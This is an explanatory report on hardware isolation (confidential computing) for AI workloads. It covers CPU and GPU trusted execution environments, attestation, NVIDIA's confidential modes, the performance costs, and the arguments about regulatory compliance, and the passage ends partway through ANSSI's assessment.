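# Hardware isolation for AI workloads: what it does for regulatory compliance and what it costs in computing speed

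## Background: protecting data while it is being processed

Hardware isolation uses the chip itself to prevent other software on the same machine, including the operating system and the machine operator's tools, from reading or changing what a running program is working on. Processor makers now aim the technique mainly at cloud computing, where customers run their programs on a provider's computers, and the industry sells it as confidential computing. AI workloads are an obvious use for it because the owners of the model and of the data fed into it often want to keep both secret. The model may have cost a great deal to train, and the data may include patient records or bank transactions.

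### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in memory or on a chip, during processing). Encrypting the first two is routine. Protecting data in use is harder because a processor ordinarily has to work on unencrypted values. Before it can multiply a patient's blood-sugar reading by a number in a model, a program has to decrypt both and place them in memory, where they stay readable until the work is done. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. However, it is slow and cannot by itself show that the right program ran, according to *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers.

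On a rented server, quite a few people may be able to read that memory. Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to create virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and to share the physical machine's hardware among them. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on one chip maker's technology (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the hypervisor in a conventional setup can read and write any region of memory, pause and copy a customer's virtual machine, and control every device that appears to be attached to it. Encryption keys are also in memory while they are in use, so someone with this access can take the keys to the customer's stored data.

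The operator has these powers, as does any intruder who gains the same privileges. The operator is whoever runs the physical machine, usually a cloud provider and its administrators. Providers try to reduce the risk with background checks on staff, access audits and separated networks. Asad and colleagues object that these controls are administrative and do not change the machine's architecture, so the customer still has to trust the operator.

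AI workloads usually involve more than two parties. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way distrust: the model's owner fears that the operator will copy the model, the data's owner fears both the operator and the model's owner, and the operator cannot assume that either customer's software is harmless. NVIDIA makes most of its money from the chips in question, but the conflict of interests is real enough. Isolation deals most directly with distrust of the operator. It does little for a data owner who fears the model's code, unless that owner can also find out which code is running.

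### Trusted execution environments

The hardware creates an isolated environment called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as providing "a level of assurance", not an absolute guarantee, of three properties. Unauthorised parties cannot view data in use inside the TEE (data confidentiality), and they cannot add to, remove or alter that data (data integrity) or the code (code integrity). The consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based TEE that can also give evidence of its own state.

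The argument for putting the protection in hardware is that any layer of software depends on the layers beneath it. An application cannot protect itself against a hostile operating system, nor an operating system against a hostile hypervisor. A mechanism in the silicon has almost nothing beneath it. However, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, that the consortium never defines "hardware-based" and that it is unclear whether the term includes firmware, the low-level software that a manufacturer ships with a chip. Every current design relies on some firmware.

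In AMD's version, an encryption engine sits in the memory controller, at the edge of the processor. Data is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches, and the engine encrypts it on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back. A small separate processor on the same chip generates a different key for each virtual machine and never gives the hypervisor a key in unencrypted form. A hypervisor that reads a protected machine's memory therefore gets only ciphertext.

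Encrypting memory was not enough. AMD's first version for virtual machines, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), appeared in 2017 and let the hypervisor read the contents of the processor's registers whenever control returned to it. A second version encrypted the registers too, but a malicious hypervisor could still replace a memory page with an old copy or swap one page for another without decrypting anything. The current version, SEV-SNP, adds a table that records, for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, which virtual machine owns the page and at which address it should appear. The processor checks this table when a protected machine accesses its private memory. According to Asad and colleagues, SEV-SNP guarantees that a read either returns the value the machine last wrote there or raises an error.

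TEEs come in two main forms, which differ in how much software runs inside them. Process-based TEEs protect part of a single program. The best-known example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), from 2015. The developer puts the sensitive part of the application in a protected region, called an enclave, and leaves the rest outside to interact with the operating system. This is laborious, and a developer who misjudges which variables are sensitive can leak them. In the first version of SGX, all the enclaves on a machine also had to share about 128 megabytes of protected memory, far less than the 2 gigabytes or so needed for an AI model with one billion parameters at two bytes each. Intel later made the memory more flexible, and in 2022 it announced that SGX would continue only on its Xeon server processors.

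Virtual-machine-based TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The protected machine is called a confidential virtual machine. This family includes AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), introduced in May 2021, and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Cloud providers have adopted confidential virtual machines mainly because applications run in them without changes to their source code. Arm's design is the least established of the three. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists it as not yet available in production clouds in early 2026, although Arm has described a server processor that implements it, Fujitsu's Monaka.

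This convenience comes with a larger trusted computing base, meaning the hardware, firmware and software that must all work correctly for the protection to hold. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency, divides this base into the manufacturer's part, which is the processor with its memory controller, encryption engine and firmware, and the user's part, which is the software running inside the TEE. With SGX the user's part can be a few thousand lines of code, few enough for someone to review, while with a confidential virtual machine it includes an entire operating system. The difference is smaller in practice because many SGX users rely on frameworks that put a complete application into the enclave, and ANSSI observes that this negates the benefit. Both approaches remove the hypervisor and the host's operating system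 from the trusted computing base, which is the main reason for a cloud customer to use them.

### Four kinds of attacker

Whether a TEE is secure depends on who is attacking it. ANSSI distinguishes four attackers, by what each can reach.

| Attacker | Example | What the attacker can do | Do the chip makers' designs aim to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | A different customer on the same physical machine | Pick up traces of a neighbour's work, or break out of its own virtual machine and gain an administrator's powers | Yes, on top of the ordinary separation between virtual machines |
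| Malicious administrator | A rogue employee or partner of the operator | Start workloads, alter them beforehand, and read or write their memory as they run | Yes, this is the main purpose |
| Physical attacker | Someone with access to the server itself, such as a malicious cloud provider | Read and write the memory chips directly, tap the connections between components, and at worst extract secrets from the processor | No, by ANSSI's account |
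| Manufacturer or its supply chain | A chip foundry, an equipment maker, or a state that can coerce one | Obtain the private keys inside the hardware | No |

Sources differ more than the table suggests on which physical attacks confidential computing covers. The Confidential Computing Consortium says it should resist "basic" physical attacks, which include reading data out of chilled memory chips and monitoring the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. It excludes only long and invasive work on the chip. Asad and colleagues, describing AMD's design, place interference with the memory bus entirely outside its protection. A buyer who reads only that a product resists "physical attacks" therefore can't tell which attacks are covered.

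The division between administrator and physical attacker is also awkward because, in most clouds, the same company employs the administrators and owns the building. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the design protects against the company as operator of the hypervisor but relies on it as host of the hardware. This distinction makes sense for a customer who worries about one dishonest employee with remote access. It is much less comfortable for a customer who worries about the company itself, or about a government that can give the company orders. ANSSI's verdict on the technology depends largely on this difference.

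A TEE also cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off, and it does not fix faults in the customer's own software. An application with weak passwords is as easy to break into inside a TEE as outside one.

### Attestation and the release of keys

A remote customer cannot see whether any of this protection is on. A dishonest operator could run the customer's program in an ordinary virtual machine and claim otherwise, or change the program before starting it. Attestation lets a remote party check what is running, using a report signed by the chip that identifies the hardware, firmware and software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the standard names for the roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party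 uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to hand over a health record.

The process starts with measurement, which in this field means taking a cryptographic fingerprint of the software. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, and a change to a single byte of the input produces a completely different string. On SEV-SNP, the chip's security processor computes the measurement as the virtual machine is loaded, page by page. In simplified form, the running value *d* after page *i* is

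*d*ᵢ = SHA-384(*d*ᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(contentsᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

where SHA-384 is the hash function. Since each value includes the one before it, the final result depends on every measured page, on where each page sits and on the order of loading.

The security processor then puts the final measurement into a report of about one kilobyte, along with the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is allowed, and signs the report. The signing key is derived from the firmware version and secrets that AMD burns into each chip at the factory, so no two chips share a key, and each chip's key changes when its firmware is updated.

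The verifier then must check that the signature comes from a real AMD chip and not from software that imitates one. It does this by following a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs the certificate for an intermediate key, which covers that family of processors, and the intermediate key signs the certificate for the individual chip's key. The secret in the chip and the manufacturer's certificate for it together form the root of trust, on which the rest of the process depends. The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could replace a copy downloaded during the check with a fake.

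A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip produced the report. The verifier must still check that the measurement matches the one the customer calculated in advance, that the firmware is recent enough, and that debugging is off. Calculating the measurement in advance is difficult because even a timestamp that a build tool leaves in one file will change it. The report also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine fills in. If the verifier first sends a random number and then finds it in that field, the report is new and not a replay of an old one. The virtual machine can also use the field for the hash of a public key, which ties an encrypted connection to that machine.

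The customer's secrets should enter the TEE only after these checks. ANSSI explains that the program's code is not encrypted before it starts, so the host could read any password or key packed inside it. The program must therefore arrive without secrets and receive them from outside once it has passed attestation. In most deployments the secret is a key that decrypts data or a model already stored on the provider's disks. Attestation confirms which software was loaded, but does not show whether that software is well written or what happens to it afterwards.

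### A worked example: an encrypted model and one patient

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), draft report IR 8320E from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), demonstrates the whole sequence. In its example, a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX on Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a small model that estimates diabetes risk. Knoll works for Intel, and the key service and verifier in the example are Intel products. NIST released the draft on 29 May 2026 for comment until 13 July, and described it in the announcement as "an example approach".

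Before the run, a script encrypts the model file and registers the decryption key with a key broker, a service that holds keys and releases them under a stated policy. In real use, an administrator would do this before uploading anything to the cloud.

1. The program in the virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. It keeps the private key, obtains an attestation report from the TDX hardware, and sends the report with the public key to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service.
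2. Intel Trust Authority appraises the report and returns a token that records the result.
3. The program forwards the token to the key broker and asks for the model's key.
4. The broker compares the token with its policy. If they agree, it fetches the key from a separate key management system, which applies a policy of its own, and encrypts the key so that only the holder of the program's private key can open it.
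5. The program opens the reply and decrypts the model in protected memory.

An administrator who intercepts the broker's reply cannot decrypt it, because the private key exists only inside the TEE. Once the model is ready, the script submits eight values for one sample patient, including an age of 37, a blood glucose of 128 and a body mass index of 36.5. The model returns "high-risk": 1, and the program clears the decrypted model from memory. The released key protects the model but not the patient's values, which arrive separately over a web connection and rely on memory isolation once inside the TEE.

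The demonstration also shows how much depends on the policy. According to the draft, the broker releases the key only if the machine's trusted computing base is up to date, but the sample policy printed just above that statement sets "enforce_tcb_upto_date" to false. The policy also lists no expected measurement of the software. As printed, it requires little more than evidence that some TDX machine made the request, and ANSSI calls evidence of a genuine TEE meaningless for security unless it is tied to evidence of the code inside. Bartock and colleagues warn readers about some of the other shortcuts they took for simplicity, such as storing passwords in an unencrypted file, but not about the lax policy. A system based on the example would need a stricter one.

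### Two questions: law and speed

A diabetes model of this size runs easily on an ordinary processor. Large AI models run on GPUs, which need isolation of their own, and the organisations that use them are often subject to data protection, health, financial or AI law. These organisations need to know whether switching on hardware isolation satisfies the legal duties that apply to their data and models, and how much it slows computing. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal performance when models answer requests, which is a vendor's figure and an upper limit.

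There is no quick answer to how much hardware isolation helps with regulatory compliance, because most of the rules require an outcome, such as security appropriate to the risk, rather than a specific technology. Massimo Attoresi, writing for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, therefore treats confidential computing as one of several layers of protection, to be chosen after a risk assessment.

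## How isolation is extended to the GPUs that run AI

A confidential virtual machine protects the CPU's work and the memory assigned to that machine, but not the GPU, which is a separate device with its own cores and memory. In most servers, the GPU connects to the CPU through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link for add-in hardware. The operator can monitor that link, so sending a model to an ordinary GPU would expose the model to the operator again. NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with the Hopper-generation H100 GPU, extends the virtual machine's protection to the GPU. It was the first commercial design of its kind.

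NVIDIA has published only an outline of how confidential mode works, and most of the software is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested one H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine with AMD SEV-SNP.

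### From the virtual machine to the GPU

Suppose a hospital's confidential virtual machine holds a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and a prompt about a patient. The CPU keeps both encrypted in memory. In an ordinary server, the GPU would fetch them by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read the computer's memory without involving the CPU. A confidential virtual machine blocks this because it is designed to treat every attached device as untrusted.

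Instead, the data goes through a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The operator can access it too, so the software has to encrypt anything secret before putting it there.

1. At start-up, NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU, the GPU System Processor (GSP), agree on a master secret using a standard protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). On the H100, this secret yields 44 keys for different parts of the GPU and different directions of travel.
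2. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a block of the weights and places it in the bounce buffer. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also attaches a tag, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the block.
3. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the block over PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes it to GPU memory.
4. The model's answer returns by the same route in reverse, under a different key.

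An operator who watches the buffer or the PCIe link should see only ciphertext. Resending an old block does not work, because each channel has a counter that advances with every block, and the tag on a repeated block fails the check.

The weights move this way when the model loads, and prompts and generated words do so continually as the model answers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, observed the mechanism on the B200, a GPU from the generation after Hopper. They counted 17,505 decryption calls while 8.25 gibibytes of data moved from the GPU to the CPU. Each call handled about 517 kilobytes, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. The CPU has to do its share of this encryption in software, which is one reason confidential mode slows some workloads.

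### The command channel

The CPU also sends the GPU commands for processing the data. Each kernel launch command runs one function and includes its arguments, such as the addresses of the data, and settings for how to divide the work. In an ordinary server, the CPU sends these commands unencrypted. An operator who could read them would learn about the model's structure, and one who could change them might alter the result.

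Outsiders know less about this step because the launch code belongs to the closed part of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. Asad and Grunseid describe an encrypted channel that carries every launch to the GSP. Gu and colleagues, who instrumented the driver, found that the GSP handles the driver's management commands, but they suspect that a different security processor on the GPU, called SEC2, fetches and checks the launches. The difference matters little to a customer, since either processor would be inside the protected boundary.

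Gu and colleagues identified six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU and checked each for anything a hostile host could read or change.

| Route | What it carries | What they found exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Queue positions and message headers; changing them could repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data that the driver reads or writes | The time a transfer takes, which hints at its size |
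| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Operations that give CPU and GPU a common set of addresses | Queue positions and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase memory no longer in use | The orders themselves, which are signed but readable, and completion signals that a host could alter |
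| CUDA | Prompts, weights, kernel code and launches | Unknown, because the software is closed |

These exposures reveal when the GPU is doing certain things, and some give the host limited influence over the order of events, but none reveals prompts or model weights. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and signals as well.

The last row matters most to an AI customer because it covers the route that prompts and weights take. Indirect evidence suggests that encryption works there as NVIDIA describes. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect the keys for the copy engines, and the decryption calls that Asad and Grunseid counted are consistent with NVIDIA's description. These findings reasonably support the claim that bulk data is encrypted, but they support the claim that launches are protected much more weakly.

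### GPU memory and cores

On the H100, data stays unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the cores need it in that form, so the GPU protects it by controlling access. Most of the memory becomes a compute protected region, which the host cannot read. Once a computing core has used this region, the hardware blocks that core from accessing memory outside the region. A copy engine can move data out, but encrypts it on the way.

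The H100's physical layout also helps protect its memory, which is inside the same package as the processor. A CPU's memory chips usually sit on separate modules, with wiring that an attacker can reach. To tap the H100's memory, an attacker would have to open the package, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from what the design is meant to resist.

Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, describe data on the B200 as staying encrypted in GPU memory as well. The two generations may differ, but this description is not evidence that the B200 encrypts its memory, because they set out to measure speed and took the security guarantee as given.

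A firewall in the GPU also hides most of its control registers, the small storage cells through which a host configures a device. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%. With the mode on, 1,042 locations were still readable, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of them do. The researchers asked the company to explain why these locations need to stay readable.

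### Combining the two attestations

The GPU has its own root of trust. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each chip during manufacturing and states that software, firmware and the host system never have access to it. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the attestation report. A chain of five certificates connects the second key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

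A verifier program in the virtual machine checks this chain against its own copy of the root certificate and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates. It then compares the report's 64 records of firmware and settings with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

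The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. It doesn't show that the data is safe, because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's protection of the virtual machine. The virtual machine holds the prompt and weights before they reach the GPU, and its driver holds the keys that protect the link. It can also configure the GPU. An operator who broke into the virtual machine could copy the data before encryption, or take the keys and decrypt the traffic. The program that checks the GPU's report also runs there, and an operator who controlled it could make it approve any report. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, so known weaknesses in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP also affect the GPU.

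A remote customer therefore needs evidence from both chips. The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine, which should include the expected driver and verifier, and the GPU's report identifies the device at the other end of the link. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service can check both reports together. In NVIDIA's reference design for AI data centres, a key broker releases the model's decryption key only after this check, much as in NIST's diabetes example but with a GPU added. The cloud company Corvex (2026) instead uses Intel's verification service for both reports. With either service, the customer relies on both the CPU maker and the GPU maker.

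### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Many large models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so operators split them across several. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, usually through switching chips called NVSwitches. These results are computed from the prompt and the weights, so an attacker who could read them might learn about both. NVIDIA's three generations of confidential mode differ most in how they treat this traffic.

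The first software releases for Hopper allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe mode, which gives one virtual machine several GPUs but encrypts only the traffic between CPU and GPU, leaving data sent between GPUs over NVLink unencrypted. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, attribute the lack of NVLink encryption to performance reasons. Someone with access to the links or switches inside the server could therefore read or alter what the GPUs exchange, even if every GPU is in confidential mode and every attestation check passes.

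Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic across up to eight GPUs in NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers. Asad and Grunseid ran eight B200s this way, and Corvex announced in March 2026 that it had put the same setup into production. Both cases show that the feature works outside NVIDIA's laboratories, but neither is a security test comparable to the work on the H100.

The eight-GPU limit no longer applies to every Blackwell system. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026). *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, from the Russian trade publication ServerNews, lists Google Cloud among the first providers to offer this protection at rack scale. Google is also making confidential virtual machines with a smaller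 Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, generally available.

NVIDIA designed the third generation, Rubin, around the rack. It describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, and its technical post on the platform calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* adds that the rack encrypts data on every bus. NVIDIA makes both the rack's CPUs and its GPUs, so a customer relies on one chip maker instead of two.

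| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption between CPU and GPU | Yes, through bounce buffers | Yes, through bounce buffers on the B200 | Yes, by NVIDIA's account |
| Encryption between GPUs | No | Yes | Yes, by NVIDIA's account |
| GPUs in one encrypted group | 1 | Up to 8 in HGX servers, with support for 72-GPU racks announced in October 2026 | 72 |
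| Main evidence | Security study by Gu and colleagues | NVIDIA's statements and speed tests by Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA's statements |

Customers may be able to rent new hardware before they can use its confidential computing. Patrizio (2026) reported on 1 October in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave, a large provider of rented GPUs, was offering Vera Rubin NVL72. In a release later that month, CoreWeave wrote only that it "intends" to offer Rubin's confidential computing, beginning with selected bare-metal machines.

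On a bare-metal machine, the customer rents the whole computer and runs all the software on it, without the provider's hypervisor. Google's rack-scale service is also bare-metal. NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal in October 2026, alongside confidential virtual machines and confidential containers, which put each packaged application in its own small protected virtual machine. NVIDIA says on its product page that the bare-metal form keeps the provider outside the trusted boundary, but does not explain how it protects CPU memory from a company that owns the machine. In the design that Gu and colleagues studied, the confidential virtual machine protected CPU memory, so their findings do not show how the bare-metal form would protect it.

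### TDISP: admitting the GPU to private memory

Bounce buffers are a workaround for a virtual machine that cannot trust its devices. The PCIe standard now includes a way to establish that trust, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). Once a virtual machine has accepted a device under TDISP, the device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt each block in software and copy it into a shared buffer. Programmers also have fewer chances to leave data unencrypted by mistake.

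Much of the process depends on a TEE security manager, a trusted component outside the host's operating system. In AMD's version, SEV-TIO, it is firmware on a separate processor. In Intel's, TDX Connect, it is software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU. Admitting a GPU involves these steps:

1. The host starts an SPDM exchange with the GPU, and the security manager checks the GPU's identity and measurements.
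2. The security manager installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link.
3. It locks the GPU's configuration so that the host cannot change it afterwards.
4. The virtual machine examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the GPU.
5. If it accepts, the processor's memory-access hardware lets that GPU, and no unapproved device, reach the machine's private memory.

An ordinary Linux driver on the host could install the link keys just as well. According to *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, the developers' request to add the feature to Linux, the only reason to leave this to the security manager is that a virtual machine can later get confirmation about the device directly from the manager. A customer who distrusts the host couldn't rely on confirmation from the host's driver.

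Direct access requires more trust in the GPU. With bounce buffers, the GPU can read only the data that the virtual machine places in them. Under TDISP, the GPU joins the trusted computing base, and a faulty or compromised one could read private memory that it doesn't need for its work.

Software support for direct access has lagged behind the hardware. *Secure AI*, a sales page from the server maker Supermicro, advertises Blackwell as the first GPUs capable of this kind of trusted input and output. But Gu and colleagues note that, according to the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, both Hopper and Blackwell supported only encrypted transfers through bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid found bounce buffers still in use with version 595 in June 2026, so customers who had bought Blackwell for direct access did not yet have it.

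Linux also needs changes, which its developers are making in four phases. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists the phases as link encryption, the procedure for locking and accepting a device, direct access to private memory, and device attestation. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication. On 25 February, Kardashevskiy proposed patches for the second phase on AMD processors.

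Intel's version was further behind. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption for TDX Connect in March and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". Gao (2026), in *Introduce a "tdx_host" device*, records that the maintainers merged some groundwork into a development branch in May. Direct access to private memory, which would let a GPU work without bounce buffers, is part of the third phase. A buyer who wants it needs a CPU, GPU, NVIDIA driver and operating system that all support it.

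### Functions that confidential mode disables

Most programs run unmodified in confidential mode, but the mode by design disables or restricts a few functions that engineers use to make AI software fast. On its product page, NVIDIA promises protection with no code changes, although its FAQ limits this to "many supported workloads".

Confidential mode restricts fine-grained timing because an attacker could use precise timings to infer something about secret data. Programs normally measure how long a GPU operation takes by placing markers, called events, before and after it. Asad and Grunseid report that in confidential mode the measured interval can even be negative. This disrupts autotuners, programs that time several versions of a function and select the fastest. FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions for language models, now uses a different GPU clock in confidential mode, which lets its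 autotuner compare versions properly again.

Kernel profiling is also unavailable in confidential mode. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still starts, but it doesn't record GPU activity in detail because that record could leak protected memory. Engineers can still trace the calls that programs make to the operating system. To time individual kernel launches, Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPU in debug mode, which slowed it down, and they excluded those runs from their speed results. An engineer investigating why a model is slow in confidential mode may therefore have to reproduce the problem with the protection off, where the cause might not appear.

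The third loss affects models split across several GPUs. An NVSwitch can normally send data from one GPU to many at once, which is called multicast, but confidential mode blocks this. One FlashInfer routine, which adds up partial results from all the GPUs and rescales the total in a single operation, depends on multicast and has to use another method in confidential mode.

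## Three positions on whether hardware isolation is enough

Specialists disagree about whether isolation gives enough protection to justify these restrictions. Chip makers and software vendors argue that it lets organisations run regulated AI on rented machines at little cost. ANSSI considers it a useful extra layer that cannot replace a trustworthy operator. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data without trusting the server's chip maker, but for language models this is still thousands of times slower.

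### The vendors' case: regulated AI on rented machines

The vendors' argument has four premises:

1. The law requires organisations to protect personal data while they process it, as well as on disks and networks.
2. Isolation takes away the operator's access to that data.
3. Attestation gives auditors evidence that the isolation was on.
4. The workload loses only a few percent of its speed.

If all four are true, an organisation with regulated data can legally run AI on a provider's machines instead of buying its own.

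The Confidential Computing Consortium's *GDPR Compliance with Confidential Computing in the AI Era* (2025) covers the legal side most fully. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires security appropriate to the risk and mentions encryption and ongoing confidentiality among the measures. The consortium concludes that the article also "implicitly calls for" protecting data during processing. This is an interpretation, since Article 32 does not mention data being processed as a separate state to protect. The consortium makes similar arguments about other parts of the GDPR.

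| GDPR article | What it requires | The consortium's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Integrity and confidentiality, among other principles | Isolation extends both to active processing |
| 24 | The organisation responsible for the data must be able to demonstrate compliance | Logged attestation reports are strong evidence because the hardware signs them |
| 25 | Data protection by design and by default | A confidential virtual machine protects memory automatically, without separate settings for each application |
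| 34 | Telling people about a breach that puts them at high risk, unless the data was unintelligible to the intruder | The intruder gets only encrypted data, so this duty may not apply |
| 35 | An impact assessment before high-risk processing | Isolation is a measure that the assessment can cite as reducing the risk |
| 44 to 49 | Continued protection for data sent outside the EU | Operators and authorities abroad cannot read data inside a TEE |
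| 89 | Safeguards for research and statistics | Researchers can analyse records without exposing the raw data |

The argument about breaches depends on where the intruder is. Data is unencrypted inside the processor and the H100's memory, although the consortium writes that it stays encrypted during computation. An intruder in the hypervisor should get only ciphertext, but one who breaks into the application inside the TEE gets readable records, and the organisation then has no exemption. Isolation also has no effect on how much data an organisation collects, though the consortium claims that it supports data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than necessary. In a passage on training across many devices, the consortium concedes that its approach "may not directly minimize the data".

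*Confidential computing and the new regulatory focus on data in use*, an article from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, extends the first premise beyond the GDPR. Canonical points out that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework now lists data in use as a separate category, and that the UK's financial regulator expects firms to protect data in memory when they outsource computing. The article presents isolation as a middle way between trusting the provider completely and keeping sensitive work off shared machines.

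For evidence on speed, the vendors rely mostly on NVIDIA, which measured throughput losses of 1% to 7.5% on a model with 397 billion parameters. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests. NVIDIA concludes that organisations can stay compliant without "compromising on performance".

The case is most persuasive when the alternative is not to use the data at all. For example, several hospitals or banks might want to train a model on their combined records but be unable to show those records to one another. A TEE could hold all the records and release only the finished model. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Board-Ready Framework for Adopting Confidential Computing* (2026) gives company directors a sensible test. If isolation does not unblock a project, reduce a quantifiable risk, or open a new source of revenue or collaboration, it may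 be only an engineering improvement.

All these organisations have something to sell or promote, and Intel wrote the first draft of the GDPR paper, but their claims are more modest than their slogans. The GDPR paper describes isolation as one part of a wider data protection strategy. The 2026 framework adds that regulators do not mandate any single technology, and it lists the remaining risks, including faulty software inside the TEE, gaps in attestation, and side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing that reveal secret data. Ubuntu's article also says that customers still have to trust the hardware maker. The vendors do maintain that isolation means customers no longer have to trust the operator, which ANSSI disputes.

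### ANSSI's case: a useful layer under a trustworthy operator

ANSSI agrees with the vendors that isolation complements the encryption of stored and transmitted data, makes attacks from the host harder, and reduces the amount of software a customer must trust. It advises cloud customers to turn on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, even without attestation, because this is a net benefit in most cases.

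In the same paper, from October 2025, ANSSI concludes that the technology is "not secure enough" to protect data against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It says customers who face that threat must avoid shared machines run by providers they cannot trust.

These two pieces of advice are consistent because they concern different attackers. Isolation is a second barrier against a neighbouring customer if the ordinary separation between virtual machines fails. It also hinders malware with high privileges, or an administrator who tries to read memory directly. Security engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several imperfect layers that each stop some attacks. A hostile provider is much harder to stop because it controls the machine, can choose among many known attack methods, and can prepare an attack on a specific customer.

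ANSSI has several reasons to think such a provider would succeed. Researchers have regularly circumvented these protections in the ten years since the technology appeared. The provider also has physical access to the servers, which the chip makers' designs do not guard against. The operating system inside a confidential virtual machine is another weak point, because its developers assumed the hardware would be trustworthy. In the cloud, the hypervisor supplies the virtual machine's devices and interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle an event), and a hostile hypervisor can send malicious input through them. Customers would have to harden their software against this, and they usually cannot inspect all the code that starts their virtual machine. As of October 2025, no one had certified the technology, and Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating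 security products, had no profile covering it.

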